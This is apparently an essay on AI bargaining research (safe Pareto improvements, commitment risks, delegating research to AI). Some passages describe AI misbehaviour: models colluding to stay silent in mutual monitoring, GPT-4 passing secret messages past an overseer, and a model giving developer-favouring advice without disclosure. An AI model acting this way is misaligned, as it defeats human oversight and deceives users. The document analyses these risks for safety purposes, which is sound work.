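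The most important input is *r*, which is hard to estimate and is the only input that could be negative. The argument for waiting concerns *r*, because *r* should count only what AI systems would not have worked out for themselves in time. If they would redo all of today's research before anyone needed it, *r* is zero and the stakes make no difference. Even a positive *r* isn't enough to justify the work, because multiplying a tiny probability by eight billion lives makes almost any research look worthwhile. The work is justified only if the same people could not do more good elsewhere, for example in alignment.

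### Handing the research to AI assistants

The Center on Long-Term Risk already plans to delegate some of the work to AI assistants. Under DiGiovanni's agenda, people will work on the more urgent questions and prepare to hand over others. One of these is how a system's attitude to decision theory affects its reasons to use SPIs. When the Center tried current models, they mostly reasoned poorly about SPIs but helped with some conceptual tasks.

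DiGiovanni expects two bottlenecks in handing this work to AI. One is a lack of data and software suited to the subject. The other is that people can't quickly check a conceptual argument, so they will struggle to tell which tasks they can safely hand over. In mid-2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk was building a benchmark to find out. The benchmark's planned tasks include spotting where a long document confuses two meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs", separating serious objections from merely plausible ones, and repairing faulty claims whose corrections the Center has not published. The Center was also recruiting people for a four-week course on SPIs, partly to find researchers to hire.

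The best evidence on how well models judge such arguments comes from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, rated them by hand, and had language models rate them too. For each pair of critiques of the same text, a model's error was zero if it ranked them in the same order as the main human rater, and otherwise the difference between the human's two scores. The average error was 0.173 for random ratings, 0.152 for an older version of GPT-4, and 0.080 for GPT-5.

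Newer and larger models generally did better, which favours waiting. Letting a model reason at length before it answered made little difference. In ten comparisons it helped six times, hurt three times and had no effect once, and the differences were generally small relative to the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If they are right, that supports DiGiovanni's doubt. However, the models they tested all date from 2025 or earlier. The critiques written by AI were also disproportionately weak, so a model could have scored well partly by recognising style.

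In one of the largest errors, Claude Opus 4 gave a mistaken critique 0.9 out of 1 and called it excellent. A human supervisor would have to catch errors like this. The critique addressed a text that claimed to derive a moral duty from facts alone. The text argued that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. The critique objected that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave it at most 0.05, since that premise only reports a belief. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do.

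Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that AI assistants could produce convincing but badly wrong research even if none of them is trying to sabotage it. Training models to produce work that reviewers approve of tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. The assistants may also make the same errors as each other, because they share weights and training data. Five independent reviewers who each miss a flaw 10% of the time would all miss it once in 100,000 cases, but five copies with the same blind spot would all miss it once in ten.

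Bowkis and colleagues discuss research into whether the next AI system is safe, but bargaining research has the same weakness. Other sciences correct many errors through experiments, but researchers can't test a theory of how to avoid war between AI systems by starting one. A shared error could also be especially dangerous here, because two systems that had accepted the same bad argument for committing early would both do so.

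An AI assistant may also be biased. In *Value Leakage*, as summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI, and it mostly did not disclose this influence. A model asked to design fair bargaining rules for AI systems might favour its developer in the same way. DiGiovanni is less worried about deliberate sabotage, because a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) benefits every party and a misaligned system has no clear reason to prevent one.

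Some of the theory can probably wait. The researcher David Demitri Africa tentatively estimates that AI may automate well-defined mathematical and theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. If so, little would be lost by postponing a well-defined proof. Choosing the right assumptions is harder to delegate, and SPI theory has already relied on wrong ones, as Finnveden's objection showed.

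### Better promises and better threats

Clifton's 2020 agenda has a short section on the harm such research could do. One concern is that a better understanding of credible commitment could make coercive threats more effective and more common.

In the threat game, for example, a threatener makes no threat if it expects the target to dismiss the threat as a bluff. A reliable way for AI systems to prove what they will do, even one intended for peace treaties, would let the threatener commit to carrying out the threat and prove that commitment. The target would then give in, so the threat would become profitable.

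The target of a threat can also use the method to prove that it will never give in. Hammond and colleagues make the same point about commitments in general, and compare defensive ones to a policy of refusing to negotiate with terrorists. But if both sides can use the method, each has more reason to commit before the other does.

Human history is more encouraging. Clifton notes that enforceable contracts and similar improvements seem to have brought large gains from trade. But a purely technical device might enforce a blackmailer's threat, which courts won't do.

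In the invented calculation, a small harm would cancel the benefit. If the research also raised the chance of a disastrous conflict from 2% to just over 2.02%, it would make disaster more likely overall.

### Formal strategy in the Cold War

Clifton also warns against naively applying idealised models of rational behaviour, and cites Fred Kaplan's history of the American nuclear strategists for the argument that this did more harm than good in parts of Cold War strategy. In an extreme case, John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The case for attacking first, which looks strong if one treats the game as fixed, looks much weaker if each side can build forces that survive an attack and strike back, as both governments did.

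Formal analysis also helped explain why such forces were safer, as in Ellsberg's comparison of exposed missiles with submarines. The Cold War is therefore evidence that theory can mislead powerful people, but we can't tell from it whether they would have done better without theory. Clifton proposes studying how formal research has influenced real decisions, including the use of game theory in the Cold War and of cryptography in computer security.

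AI developers could easily make a similar mistake. A developer who knows only the simplest version of Chicken might conclude that its system should commit first. Another might have built the second algorithm from the 2024 theorem on SPIs into a product before anyone found the flaw. That would have given rivals a reason to renegotiate more aggressively.

### Cooperation against people

AI systems that can cooperate can also collude against everyone else. Hammond and colleagues note that such collusion needn't be illegal, and that it may be hard to tell whether simple systems intend it.

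Suppose a developer has two AI models monitor each other and rewards each for reporting the other's misconduct. The models could then face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which staying silent is cooperating and reporting is defecting. The developer wants both to report, and in the ordinary game, theory predicts that they will. But if the models can read each other's code, Tennenholtz's program allows them both to stay silent. The same kind of cooperation that could benefit two rival companies would therefore undermine the developer's monitoring, which relies on the models' rivalry.

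Several methods for making AI safe rely on AI systems not colluding with each other. Hammond and colleagues mention adversarial training, in which one system looks for another's weaknesses, and the use of AI systems to help people oversee other AI systems. Models can hide their communication, however. In one experiment they report, GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time in passing a secret message to another model without an equally capable overseer noticing, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5.

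Collusion doesn't depend on research into commitments, though. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, and researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. Those programs were far simpler than today's language models. Better commitment tools could make collusion more stable and harder to break up, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

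SPIs protect only the parties to the bargain. Two misaligned systems that settled their disputes with little loss would have more resources left to use against people. Whether people would be safer if the systems fought depends on how well people could survive the fighting.

### Training a model to give in or to refuse

A developer could train its model to be more conciliatory to make conflict less likely, or firmer to deter threats. Clifton's threat game shows how either approach could backfire if the threatener knows how often the target gives in and can bind itself to punish a refusal.

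| Target gives in | Threatener's average gain from a threat | Result | Target's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 3.6 | It threatens, and carries out 20% of its threats | 6 |
| 40% of the time | 0.8 | It threatens, and carries out 60% of its threats | 8 |
| 20% of the time | −0.6 | It makes no threat | 0 |

A model that gives in to threats 20% of the time and becomes more conciliatory will attract threats that nobody would have made before. If a model that gives in 80% of the time becomes firmer but stops at 40%, it will still attract threats, and the threatener will carry out three times as many of them. Lowering the rate to 20% deters only threateners who notice and care about their own losses. Against one who threatens regardless, the target would lose 9 on average, more than in any row of the table.

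If a developer gets this wrong, every copy of the model will have the same flaw. A threatener that learns how one copy responds will have a good idea of how the others will respond.

### Which proposals carry the least risk?

Tests for rash commitments look safest, because they don't give anyone a new way to bind themselves. A published failure might show a rival how to exploit a particular model, but testers can report it privately to the developer. Removing spite from models also seems fairly safe. Hammond and colleagues suggest changing training data or methods to reduce vengefulness and the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. A less vengeful system may be worse at deterring some attacks, but the change doesn't give anyone a better means of attack.

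SPIs carry more risk of harm, though less than most attempts to change how a system bargains. DiGiovanni points out that they leave each party's demands unchanged, so, other things being equal, they don't make incompatible demands or exploitation more likely. But parties may demand more if they expect an SPI to protect them. Many SPIs also work only if a rival can verify what a system will do, and a threatener could use the same means of verification.

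The riskiest proposals are therefore general-purpose tools for making and checking commitments, and training that makes a model cooperate with any other AI system. Developers could reduce the risk by limiting what a system may commit to on its own and requiring human approval for any other commitment. Hammond and colleagues list human involvement and limits on commitment power as research directions. But a company that accepted such limits could be at a disadvantage against a rival that didn't.

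Researchers also disagree about how freely to share tools that improve AI reasoning. DiGiovanni worries that the Center's benchmark could help companies advance conceptual reasoning in general, and so plans to use it only internally for now. Cooper and colleagues want to improve AI's conceptual reasoning, because they think this is likely to do good and may not be closely tied to more dangerous abilities.
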